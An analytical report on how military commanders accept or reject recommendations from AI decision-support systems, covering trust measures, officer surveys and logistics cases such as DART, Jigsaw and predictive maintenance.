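# Whether military commanders accept algorithmic recommendations in logistics and tactics

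## What it means for a commander to accept a machine's recommendation

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends options which a human can accept, change or reject. American air-defence crews used early versions in the 1980s. Current systems add machine learning and language models, which can process more reports, images and intercepts than any staff could read. Their uses range from supply and maintenance to battle planning and targeting. Most are still in research and development, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), but Israel, Ukraine and the United States have used them in war.

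American, British and NATO policy keeps a critical role in decisions for humans, according to *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022). The software's value, and much of its danger, therefore depends on what a person does with its advice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that a false output causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Likewise, correct advice helps only if the commander acts on it.

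A commander accepts a machine's recommendation by acting on it. It is not acceptance when an officer says in a survey that the system is trustworthy, or when a headquarters installs it.

### From a stock report to an order

Software could, for example, draft orders to resupply US Army artillery with shells. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how this would work. Nobody has fielded the proposed system, and soldiers now carry out the steps by voice, email, chat and spreadsheet.

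Each firing unit reports the ammunition it has, how fast it is using it and what it expects to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Other records cover depots, trucks, crews and roads. Future demand depends partly on the targets the army plans to hit, which are listed in the Maven Smart System, command software that American forces already use for targeting. Under the proposal, the software would combine all this and always keep a draft ammunition order ready for the appropriate commander to review and send. It would then plan the deliveries, much as parcel companies do.

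Other people shape the draft before the commander reads it. Someone in the firing unit supplies the shell count, and someone on the staff checks the incoming figures and may reject one. After the commander approves the delivery plan, it still needs the cooperation of the supply point, the transport unit, the waiting gun crews and the local commanders whose ground the trucks will cross. If the final order differs from the draft, a depot may have caused the change rather than the commander.

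Targeting has a longer chain, and more of it lies out of the commander's sight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give an invented but concrete case:

1. Analysts ask the software for targets. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian objects, for each entry.
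2. A targeting analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. The software pairs available platforms with munitions.
3. New intelligence suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst asks again, this time only for weapons already on station, and the software returns an option with a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate.
4. An officer, a military lawyer and the authorising commander weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians.

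A commander can refuse a recommended strike, but it is harder to refuse the ranking behind it because the commander may never have seen the lower-ranked options. Some choices are made even earlier, before an operator sees any proposed target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, traces them to when people decide which classes of person legally count as targets, whether soldiers or software should sort individuals into those classes, and which features in the data should determine the sorting.

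Software can also shorten the chain. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel warned that one complex system may combine several analyses, each of which used to involve a human, into a single output. The human then only approves or rejects the plan. A commander's approval can therefore be the last of half a dozen checks or the only one, and a record that reads "approved" won't show which.

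When a system is fully automated, the commander has no recommendation to accept. Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode in which the operator decides on each engagement and an auto-fire mode in which the system engages targets by itself. Blanchard and Bruun observe that the setting and the rules of engagement determine whether such a machine supports a decision or carries one out.

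### Following bad advice, refusing good advice

Much of what a staff gives its commander consists of courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out which forces do what, and in what order, to achieve the commander's aim. Staffs have always prepared these by hand, often several at a time, but software can now produce them too. The commander may accept a plan as it is, change it, or reject it and have the work start again.

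Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or failing to act because the system gave no alert, which they call an error of omission. In the ammunition case, a commander commits an error of commission by signing a draft order that sends shells to a battery that no longer needs them, because the battery's stock report was a day old. The staff commits an error of omission if it does not act on another battery's radio messages describing heavy firing, because no shortage warning appeared on the screen, and that battery runs out of shells. Errors of omission are easy to undercount because there is no recommendation to log.

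Algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice because it comes from an algorithm. A commander who rejects a recommended delivery route because a bridge is down is not showing algorithm aversion. To establish aversion, a researcher has to show that the same person would have taken the same advice from a human. Kahn and colleagues argue that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but that a person without that bias may not be averse either and may just be using the tool as intended.

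Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Suppose a system is nearly always right about friendly fuel stocks but little better than a guess about where the enemy will cross a river. An officer who relies equally on both outputs is badly calibrated, even if that reliance matches the system's average reliability. Balis and O'Neill add that too little trust can be as risky as too much. A good record does not by itself produce calibration, because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

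### Four measures that go under one name

Studies of whether soldiers "trust" or "accept" AI measure at least four different things.

The cheapest measure of acceptance is stated trust, which surveys collect by asking officers how far they trust a system, usually on a numbered scale. Surveys can also reach generals who would never sit through an experiment. The answers are useful because people who distrust a system may never buy it or train with it, but they are a weak guide to what someone will do with a given piece of advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, found a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated one bad assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability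 and still followed it on 61% of the final trials. A commander with no other source of stock figures might well do the same.

Researchers measure hypothetical willingness with scenarios, in which an officer reads about a strike or a supply plan and says whether he or she would approve it. The researcher can change one detail, such as the number of civilians near the target, and keep everything else the same, which is only partly possible in an exercise and impossible in war. Scenarios are therefore useful for finding which considerations make officers more or less willing to approve. However, they predict actual acceptance rates poorly, because respondents face no inquiry or other consequences for a wrong answer, and some will report what they think a good officer ought to do.

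Observed decisions come from experiments and exercises in which someone receives advice and acts on it. The crudest record is accept or reject. It has an obvious hole: the person might have chosen the same thing unaided. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then allow a change. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two scores that such a design allows. The switch fraction is how often people drop their initial answer for the machine's. The weight of advice handles quantities:

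weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A planner who first asks for 400 shells, sees a recommendation of 600 and settles on 500 has moved halfway toward the recommendation, giving it a weight of 0.5. This weight doesn't measure whether the change was wise. To judge that, researchers must know the right answer, which they can in an experiment because they wrote the problem.

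Experiments that objectively measure whether people can tell good AI advice from bad sacrifice realism and often use the wrong participants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers reporting such experiments, selected from 729 search results. Twenty of the 22 used novices, and the tasks came largely from education, business and leisure, so applying the findings to a brigade headquarters is risky.

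Use in the field provides realistic evidence of acceptance, but it has the worst records. A count of licences or active users shows only that the software is present. A log of approvals comes closer to measuring acceptance, but it seldom shows whether the approver looked at the evidence or what would have happened without the software. Civilian records have the same problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on conversations with language models, notes that the transcripts leave users' private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Military logs are also usually secret, and in many cases nobody ever finds out whether the recommendation was right.

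### Two commanders who each accept 80

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Two commanders each accept 80 of the 100. A decision counts as sound if it accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. The third row shows, for comparison, a commander who accepts all 100.

| | Accepts right advice | Rejects right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Rejects wrong advice | Sound decisions |
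|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commander | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 96 |
| Second commander | 62 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 64 |
| Signs everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The first two commanders both accepted 80% of the recommendations, so the acceptance rate alone would not distinguish them. Yet the first rejected nine in ten of the bad recommendations, while the second accepted nine in ten of them and rejected 18 good ones. The second commander made 64 sound decisions out of 100. Accepting every recommendation unread would have produced 80, and accepting 80 at random would have produced 68 on average.

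Raees and Papangelis argue that agreement with an AI does not show when the person was right or how the advice changed the person's mind. Similarly, the commander who signs everything gets 80 decisions right without exercising any judgment. That score depends entirely on the software, and it will fall as soon as the software meets conditions it handles badly.

The second commander's 18 wrong acceptances are errors of commission, the kind of error associated with automation bias. The 18 wrong refusals are not yet evidence of algorithm aversion, because the table does not give the reason for them. Perhaps this commander accepts recommendations that fit expectations, rejects those that are surprising, and would treat a human adviser the same way. The ICRC expects overreliance to be worse when an output matches what the user already thought, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier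 work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less closely.

The sum also gives every error the same weight. Two wrong acceptances out of 100 is an excellent record if both concern tyres, but if one is a strike on a house full of people, a total of 96 would do little to excuse it.

### Why supply and combat may differ

Feedback is faster in logistics, at least for the simpler questions. An officer can see the next morning whether a battery has its shells, and one who followed a bad estimate soon learns to check the next. Balis and O'Neill note that data on one's own forces is the easiest to verify, whereas nobody can reliably determine an enemy's intentions. Armies also fight rarely, and when they do, the result of a decision may appear late and have several causes. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) similarly distinguishes predictions based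 on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. How much fuel a truck will burn is the first kind of prediction, but some supply questions also involve predicting people, since how many shells a battery will need next week depends on what the enemy does.

Tactical decisions are also harder to reverse than logistical ones, since a staff can call back a convoy after it leaves and can't do that with a shell. But plans become difficult to change well before anyone fires. American joint air planning runs on a 72-hour cycle, and according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the target list locks 36 hours before execution. To add a target after that, planners must pull aircraft from other missions, which forces further changes throughout the plan. A commander who rejects the software's plan late in the cycle may have no other plan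 to use.

A bad resupply order mostly endangers the army's own people, such as gunners left without ammunition or drivers sent down the wrong road, while a bad target recommendation can kill civilians. The ICRC insists that legal responsibility for such judgments stays with individuals and their commanders and cannot pass to a machine. That responsibility includes command responsibility, a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes that he or she knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. It is hard to predict how this affects acceptance. A commander who will have to answer for the deaths might check the software's advice more carefully, or might welcome having that advice on record.

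## What senior officers say would make them trust AI

Generals and admirals have a large say in which software their forces adopt and how subordinates use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the main American survey of the officers from whom the US military will draw its future generals and admirals. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, asked officers studying there and at the Naval War College how much they would trust a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. Most were between 36 and 55.

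In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko reported nearly 100 usable responses. The officers were a convenience sample, meaning people the researcher could reach, so their answers do not represent the US military as a whole.

### How the survey worked

Lushenko used a conjoint survey, in which respondents judge a series of invented cases that differ in several features at once, and the researcher then works out how much each feature affected their judgments. This method is useful because many officers, if asked directly whether precision or human control matters more, will say that both matter.

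Each package described a technology by nine features:

- where it operated: on the ground, in the air or in space
- its mission, such as strikes, intelligence collection, communications relay or protection
- its precision: moderate, substantial or maximum
- who controlled it: a human, the machine, or a mix of the two
- how many civilian casualties it caused
- how many friendly soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission: a low, medium or high amount
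- who regulated it: nobody, the United States or an international body
- which other country had adopted it: China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia

A computer chose the level of each feature at random, which produced some odd combinations, such as a communications relay that caused civilian casualties. Each officer rated nine packages from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

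converted rating = (rating − 1) ÷ 4

A neutral 3 becomes 0.5.

Because of the random draw, the fully autonomous packages were on average as precise and as deadly as those under mixed control, so any gap between their ratings must come from autonomy or chance. The fully autonomous packages averaged 0.59 and the mixed ones 0.68, so full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09. Statisticians call the two averages marginal means and the gap an average marginal component effect.

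Lushenko collected nine ratings from each officer, more than 800 in all. This makes the averages steadier than 100 single answers would, but it doesn't make the sample any broader. To check for careless answers, Lushenko showed one package twice, before and after the main nine, and the two ratings agreed 87% of the time. But the officers worked quickly. Lushenko took a completion time of one to ten minutes as a sign of attention, so even an officer who took ten minutes spent only about a minute on each package.

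### Civilian casualties had the largest effect

| Feature of the technology | Compared with | Effect on trust | Mean trust (0 to 1) | Same mean on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 | 0.47 | 2.9 |
| Full autonomy | Mixed control | −0.09 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 | 0.68 | 3.7 |
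| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 | 0.70 | 3.8 |

Officers rated technologies with the most civilian casualties about one and a quarter points lower on the five-point scale than those with the fewest. If the effects add up, a technology would need all four of the improvements in the table to make up for that. These figures are changes in the average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability that an officer trusts AI. An effect of −0.31 means that the average rating fell by 0.31 points, not that 31% fewer officers trusted the technology.

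The number of casualties that produced this drop is less clear. Lushenko mentions levels of 20–22 and 200–220 when discussing the results, but one officer objected to any system that could cause "1k–2k" civilian casualties to save no more than two soldiers. The officers may therefore have been reacting to hundreds or thousands of casualties. This matters because the size of an effect in a conjoint survey depends on the range the researcher chose. If the worst case had been 20 casualties, precision might have looked just as important.

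Lushenko reports that trust fell once civilian casualties exceeded 20–22, however much the technology contributed to the mission. Some officers also explained how they weighed one group's lives against another's. For example, the officer who objected to the "1k–2k" system would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust scores were less negative, with even fully autonomous technology above the neutral point of 0.5 and technology with the highest civilian casualties only just below it. Officers were warier of particular combinations, and pairing full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wanted better than 95% accuracy from any strike system with no human to hold accountable.

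The finding on regulation is also weaker than it first appears. Lushenko stresses international oversight, but mean trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference well within chance. The officers evidently preferred some regulation to none. Lushenko adds that officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted it more, and suggests that approval might shield commanders from blame. But Lushenko did not vary congressional approval at random, so officers who favour it may differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect trust. The result was also only weakly significant (p < 0.10).

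### Trusting a technology and taking its advice

The officers read about a large war in which the US Army starts using a new AI-enabled military technology against an equally strong enemy, and then about the technology's features and results. The scenario does not place them in a war council or give them a recommendation to accept or reject. Lushenko nevertheless presents their answers as evidence about decisions at the strategic level, where leaders debate the use of force. Lushenko's earlier Modern War Institute essay described the same survey as a study of working with machines on the battlefield.

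The officers also knew how many civilian casualties the technology had caused when they said whether they trusted it. A commander considering a recommended strike has only an estimate of the harm, perhaps from the same software that proposed the target, and must also decide whether to believe it.

The ratings may not measure trust as Lushenko defines it. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected, and distinguishes this from judgements about whether its use is legitimate. A weapon can perform exactly as expected and still cause many civilian casualties, and regulation does not by itself make a machine more accurate, so the officers may have been rating how far they approved of each package.

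The survey results suggest that officers would have fairly high trust in software that drafts ammunition orders, because the software does not itself strike anything and a human approves each order. But stated trust is a weak predictor of whether an officer will sign a particular order.

Lushenko expects the same attitudes to hold for tactics, campaign planning and strategy, partly because senior officers have to connect all three. This is an assumption, since the survey did not compare levels of command. Lushenko also cites a study of British officers, describing it as evidence of what shapes their attitudes to AI at each level. But that study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), is about using science or technology to push a human body beyond its normal capabilities. Miron, Sattler and colleagues ran nine focus groups and surveyed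 43 serving personnel about ethical principles such as informed consent. Views on whether soldiers can freely consent to enhancement have little bearing on whether a commander should believe a target list.

### Approving AI without trusting it

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment that gives reason to doubt that attitudes carry over from one level to another. Officers at the same two colleges were divided into five groups, also in October 2023. Four groups read about AI that made tactical or strategic decisions under human or machine oversight. The fifth read a baseline version that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

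Officers were least willing to trust AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight, with trust 18.8% below the baseline and support 18.3% below. When humans oversaw the decisions, trust was 10.5% below the baseline, although this difference was significant in only one of Lushenko's two statistical tests. This version is closest to this report's subject, because Lushenko equates it with decision-support systems that predict enemy moves, suggest strategies and help with logistics. So even when humans oversaw it, officers did not trust strategic decision support more than they trusted a military AI they knew less about.

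Support for tactical AI under machine oversight was about 6.5% above the baseline, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this arrangement "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs the humans.

In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko argued that senior officers have learned to support technology they distrust because military leaders keep calling it a game changer. That may be right, but the experiment did not vary or measure pressure from superiors. A less troubling possibility is that officers believe the army needs fast targeting software because its enemies will have it, but still expect the software to make mistakes. Such officers would approve the purchase and then check the output, as a careful commander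 should.

The gap between support and trust would become a problem if distrustful officers checked everything. Lushenko notes that people can be so sceptical of AI that they constantly intervene and lose any advantage it offers. Neither experiment shows how often officers would do this, because the participants had no decisions to make.

Younger personnel may be more willing to trust AI. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They trusted the technologies more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed the most to the mission. Cadets have grown up with digital technology, but they also have little or no experience of command, so it is unclear which explains the difference. In the podcast,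 the philosopher Rob Sparrow warned that people who are used to a technology do not necessarily understand it and may not be critical enough of it.

### What Finnish and British officers add

A Finnish survey came closer to asking about reliance on a machine's output. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. They received 134 responses, a 69% response rate, from officers with roughly ten to fifteen years of service. One statement in the survey was "I could directly rely on the common operational picture generated by an AI system". A common operational picture is a shared display of where forces are and what is happening around them, and commanders base their plans on it.

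Many officers said they could rely on such a picture if the system had been tested enough and had proved reliable in practice, and if they understood how it reached its output. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single person when combining large amounts of data, though many still wanted a human to interpret the result. Others said they did not trust it yet but might later.

None of the nine features in Lushenko's survey covered testing or understanding. A conjoint survey ranks only the features its designer includes, so the American results cannot show whether officers would care more about a system's test record than about who regulates it. The written answers in the Finnish survey reveal conditions that the researchers had not thought to list, but not how much each one matters. Turunen and Keinonen also told officers to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that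 other NATO members had approved something similar, which gave officers less reason to raise regulation.

Another statement proposed that AI could run precisely defined, limited operations on its own and give orders to soldiers. Many officers objected that a human must decide on lethal force and bear responsibility for it. Some saw little harm in a machine giving an order when there was practically no other option. Others would let AI command autonomous systems but not people. A commander who believes a human must decide on lethal force might sign a routine supply order without much thought but examine a strike order closely, even if the same software had drafted both.

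Finnish opinion also shifted during the survey. Turunen and Keinonen asked whether armed forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. The answers changed markedly in the autumn of 2025, when most respondents wanted to use AI as widely as possible. They argued that limits would give an adversary the advantage. Lushenko's officers answered in October 2023, so their views may have changed too.

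The Finnish officers often cited Russia's use of AI as a reason to adopt it. But in the American conjoint survey, officers did not trust a technology more when China or Russia had adopted it, and one worried that China might already have developed countermeasures. These findings are compatible, because an enemy's use of AI can be a good reason to adopt it without being evidence that it works. In Lushenko's other experiment, however, officers who thought the United States had to keep up with other countries tended to trust AI more, though enthusiasm for AI could explain this correlation.

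British evidence on AI comes from interviews. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on conversations with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It lists legal accountability, technical limits and the involvement of private companies among the obstacles to using AI in battlefield command. Balis and O'Neill, who also used interviews and existing research, argue that commanders need to trust a system's purpose, data, process and output. They consider trust in the surrounding organisation the hardest to build and perhaps the most important. For example, a commander may doubt a recommendation because the unit that supplied the data is careless, a problem that improving the algorithm will not fix.

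### Ground troops and pilotless aircraft

People whose lives depend on a technology may judge it differently from officers surveyed at a college. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied American personnel who coordinate air support for ground forces, including joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft onto targets near friendly troops. These personnel preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire, according to Lushenko's Modern War Institute essay. Drone operators in particular disputed the finding.

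This preference was largely for a pilot overhead rather than a pilot far away, so treating it as algorithm aversion would be a mistake. A drone such as the American Reaper can fly on autopilot, but humans make its targeting decisions remotely. Troops might believe that the pilot overhead sees more, or cares more about their survival, and neither belief is about the quality of a machine's advice.

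The preference suggests that trust can change with the level of danger, which a single rating of a system cannot show. The officers in Lushenko's study did not distinguish between technologies on the ground, in the air and in space, but they were not under fire and never had to choose between a crewed aircraft and a drone.

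## Logistics: deployment plans, tanker schedules and parts that have not yet failed

Lushenko's survey results suggest that officers would trust AI with supply, and there is also evidence from actual use. American forces have used software to plan deployments for decades, and developers, journalists and auditors have recorded some of what staff did with it.

### DART and the Gulf War deployment

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had to move an army and its equipment to the Persian Gulf by air and sea. Planning such a move depends on a large database of what has to travel, through which ports and by what date. Planners edited these databases on slow shared systems. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reports that building or changing a database often took longer than the crisis itself.

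DART put the database on a planner's own workstation, together with software for testing it. The company BBN Systems and Technologies developed it with partners for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A planner used it roughly as follows:

1. The planner opened the deployment plan and picked out the movements of interest, in a table or on a map.
2. The planner entered the available aircraft and ships, what each could carry, and how much each port could handle.
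3. A simulation estimated when everything would arrive. DART drew graphs of deliveries over time and of each port's workload against its capacity.
4. If units arrived too late or a port was overloaded, the planner changed the plan and ran the simulation again.

With the older systems, days could pass between running a simulation and changing the plan in response. Berliner and colleagues put the new interval at minutes. Planners could therefore ask what would happen if a port closed, for example, and compare several courses of action before a deadline.

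Planners used DART mainly to test plans that people had proposed. To accept its output, a planner had to believe an estimate, for example that a division would arrive a week late, and then decide what to do about it. That requires much less of a staff officer than signing a plan written by a machine.

Planners also strongly influenced the software. DARPA conceived DART as a research testbed, but in the autumn of 1990 the developers turned to urgent needs identified by US Transportation Command, which runs military transport. The command issued its concept for using DART on 30 October, and the first test report and user manual are dated 16 November. Staff at Transportation Command and European Command used the software that winter. Developers held 12 progress reviews between January and October 1991, and users' incident reports and change requests influenced later versions.

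Berliner and colleagues report that several commands later used DART extensively in planning conferences, exercises and crises. This is good evidence that planners found it useful, though it comes from the developers. Their document describes DART's functions but doesn't evaluate its results, so it doesn't show how often the arrival estimates were right or how often planners disregarded them. The entry under "Risk Analysis Studies" is "None". The developers expected planners' skill to become the main limit on analysis, and warned that easier access to the data might make it necessary to improve the data's accuracy.

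DART is best known for the claim that its use in the Gulf War paid back everything the US government had spent on AI research over 30 years. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, attributes the claim to a 1994 report by the US Department of Commerce. Tate gives no calculation, and was introducing a volume of papers from the research programme that had produced DART. Checking the claim would require knowing the research spending, what the deployment would have cost without DART, and how much of the difference was due to DART.

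*Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* gives $280,000 as the cost of a typical airlift mission and counts more than 25,000 missions by 7 August 1991. At that price the airlift cost about $7 billion, so avoiding 1% of the missions would have saved around $70 million. However, that paper is about a different tool, the Airlift Deployment Analysis System, which Military Airlift Command and Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed to schedule the airlift. Any estimate of DART's savings on the airlift would have to separate its effect from that of the other tool. DART also came into use months after the deployment had begun. The payback claim may be true, but it does not show that planners followed good advice.

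### Tanker schedules at Al Udeid

American aircraft over the Middle East often refuel in flight, and planners at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar decide which tanker meets which aircraft. They used to do this with magnets on a whiteboard, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the job took five or six people more than eight hours a day. Jigsaw, a planning tool with a dual touch screen, replaced the whiteboard in March 2017.

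The Air Force launched Jigsaw with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the services adopt commercial technology. According to Acquisition Talk's *The story of US Air Force’s Kessel Run* (2021), the team had it in production in less than four months. Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit behind Jigsaw, describes its method as agile and user-centred, which means giving users a working version early and improving it based on their feedback. Planners already knew the job Jigsaw did, so they could compare its results with their experience of planning on a whiteboard.

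Published accounts agree that Jigsaw saved labour and fuel but differ on how much. The table converts gallons to pounds at 6.7 pounds per gallon.

| Source | Planning before | Planning after | Fuel saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | 5–6 people, 8 hours or more | 1–2 people, 2–3 hours | 400,000–500,000 pounds |
| Air Force Sustainment Center's *The Air Force seeks to accelerate efficiency* | 8–12 hours | 4 hours | 180,000 gallons (1.2 million pounds) |
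| Federal News Network | Whiteboards | Not given | About 200,000 gallons (1.3 million pounds) |

The later fuel savings are two and a half to three times the early ones. Heavier use of Jigsaw or a change in the number of flights could explain some of the gap, but none of the accounts gives enough detail to tell. The Air Force Sustainment Center also reported that Jigsaw improved the use of tankers by 3.6% and removed the need for 1.8 tanker flights a day. Together these figures imply about 50 tanker flights a day, so a modest improvement in each schedule saved a lot of fuel.

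The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Kessel Run delivers JIGSAW to NATO forces* credits Jigsaw with saving more than $500 million in fuel costs by the autumn of 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine valued the early savings at $750,000 to $1 million a week, which would total only $180 million to $240 million over the roughly 240 weeks since March 2017. The later fuel figure, at the same value per pound, gives about $540 million over the same period, so Kessel Run may have applied the higher rate to the whole period. Both dollar figures work out to about $13 a gallon, several times the usual price of jet fuel, so they may include the cost of flying the tankers.

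Federal News Network reported that the operations centre at Al Udeid came to use the Jigsaw planning tool for every refuelling mission it ran. Two NATO units tried the software in September 2021 and made it their main method for refuelling missions. Jonathan Clow, the Canadian officer who handled NATO's purchase, said the ultimate test was whether users trust the tool and no longer need the old method. He also said that planning was "800% faster" and took half the people half the time, but these figures conflict, because halving the time makes planning only twice as fast. Half the people working half the time would cut labour by three-quarters.

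The adoption of Jigsaw does not show that planners accept machine-made schedules. The Air Force was still adding automated planning when Federal News Network described the software, so planners using the earlier versions evidently still matched tankers to aircraft themselves. An Air Force official hoped that automation would increase the savings as much as fivefold. Planners could accept, change or reject a complete schedule proposed by software, but none of these accounts reports how often they keep one unchanged.

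When software plans more of an operation, more people have to accept its recommendations. Traditional tools schedule the aircraft that need fuel, then the tankers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Aerial Refueling Optimization Engine* describes a model that schedules both at once. It saved up to 12.6% of fuel in test scenarios but is not yet operational. If delaying one group of fighters by 20 minutes would let a single tanker serve two groups, the model could recommend the delay. A tanker planner could not approve it alone, because the fighters' commander might have good reasons to leave on time.

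### Parts that still work

Predictive maintenance means repairing or replacing a part when data suggest it will soon fail. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares it with the alternatives using the example of a tyre. In reactive maintenance, the crew drives until the tyre fails. In preventive maintenance, a mechanic replaces it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and past records to estimate when that particular tyre will fail.

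The Pentagon told the services to begin predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, the DOD Inspector General (2022) found that they had not fully implemented it on a single weapon system. Full implementation meant that maintainers regularly replaced parts because of forecasts, and not only during tests or pilot programmes.

Predictive maintenance was further along for aircraft than for ships and vehicles, partly because sensors for some aircraft had been available since 2002. The Army had fitted the technology to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, but its maintainers did not regularly replace parts or postpone scheduled work on any aircraft based on forecasts. By January 2022 the Air Force was tracking forecasts for 16 platforms and counting the parts that personnel removed because of them. The Marine Corps had started a pilot in 2020 with ten vehicles of each of two types.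 The Navy had tested how a crew responded to predictions on only one ship, the destroyer USS Mason.

The Mason's crew did not act on the predictions in the first demonstration. Navy officials told GAO that the crew was sceptical because of several problems, including incorrect algorithms. For the second demonstration, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Officials gave no numbers, and the Navy made both changes at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. Still, ignoring a faulty system and paying more attention after it improves is largely what calibrated trust requires.

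An Air Force official told the DOD Inspector General that maintainers were not always comfortable replacing a working part "based solely on computer data", and Army officials described similar reluctance. In Air Force Times' *It ain't broke, but still fix it*, Brigadier General Steven Bleymaier recalled Delta Air Lines warning the Air Force that one of the hardest changes would be teaching maintainers to replace parts that had not broken.

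The audits can't establish whether this reluctance is algorithm aversion, since a mechanic might be just as unwilling to remove a working part on a human engineer's advice. Maintainers were also short of time. Some told GAO that recording predictive work separately took them away from urgent repairs, and officials from all four services said overburdened staff hesitated to work on something that wasn't yet broken.

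Other obstacles lay in the supply system:

- Units generally had to hand in a broken part before receiving a replacement. The Air Force and Navy arranged exceptions for pilot projects, so that units could hand in parts that still worked.
- The Air Force chose components of its KC-135 tanker for predictive maintenance because it had enough spares. Three years later, it had no replacements left for them.
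- The services use maintenance hours to calculate how many maintainers a unit needs. One Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting its scheduled maintenance, and the Army had to exempt it temporarily from staff cuts.

Maintainers have a reason to dislike even accurate advice, because their unit may lose posts if they follow it. Shortages of spare parts also affected the kind of advice the Air Force used. In tests on C-5 cargo aircraft, it found sensor alerts helpful but could not always supply the parts. It then relied on maintenance and supply records for about 80% of its predictive programme, according to Major Todd Downs, who led the effort. These records allow forecasts up to two years ahead, which leaves more time to order a part.

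Units may also be able to use predictions to postpone scheduled replacements, for example when a gearbox is still in good condition. Officials told GAO that they had to be sure of the analysis before extending replacement intervals, especially for safety-critical parts. That caution makes sense, because wrongly postponing a replacement could bring down an aircraft, which is far worse than wasting a part. The flight-hour records used to schedule maintenance can also be wrong. Army officials said that pilots often round up their hours to meet training requirements, which makes aircraft appear due for maintenance sooner than they are.

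### When early replacement pays

Suppose replacing a part early costs $20,000, while letting it fail costs $200,000, including the repair, any further damage and the lost use of the aircraft. Replacing it pays when the expected cost of failure is greater than the cost of replacement:

chance of failure × $200,000 > $20,000

chance of failure > 10%

This assumes that the new part removes the risk and that the old one has no further value if it is removed.

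Replacing 100 such parts, each with a 25% chance of failing, would cost $2 million. Leaving them in place would lead to about 25 failures, which would cost $5 million. Early replacement would therefore save about $3 million, even though about 75 of the parts would have kept working.

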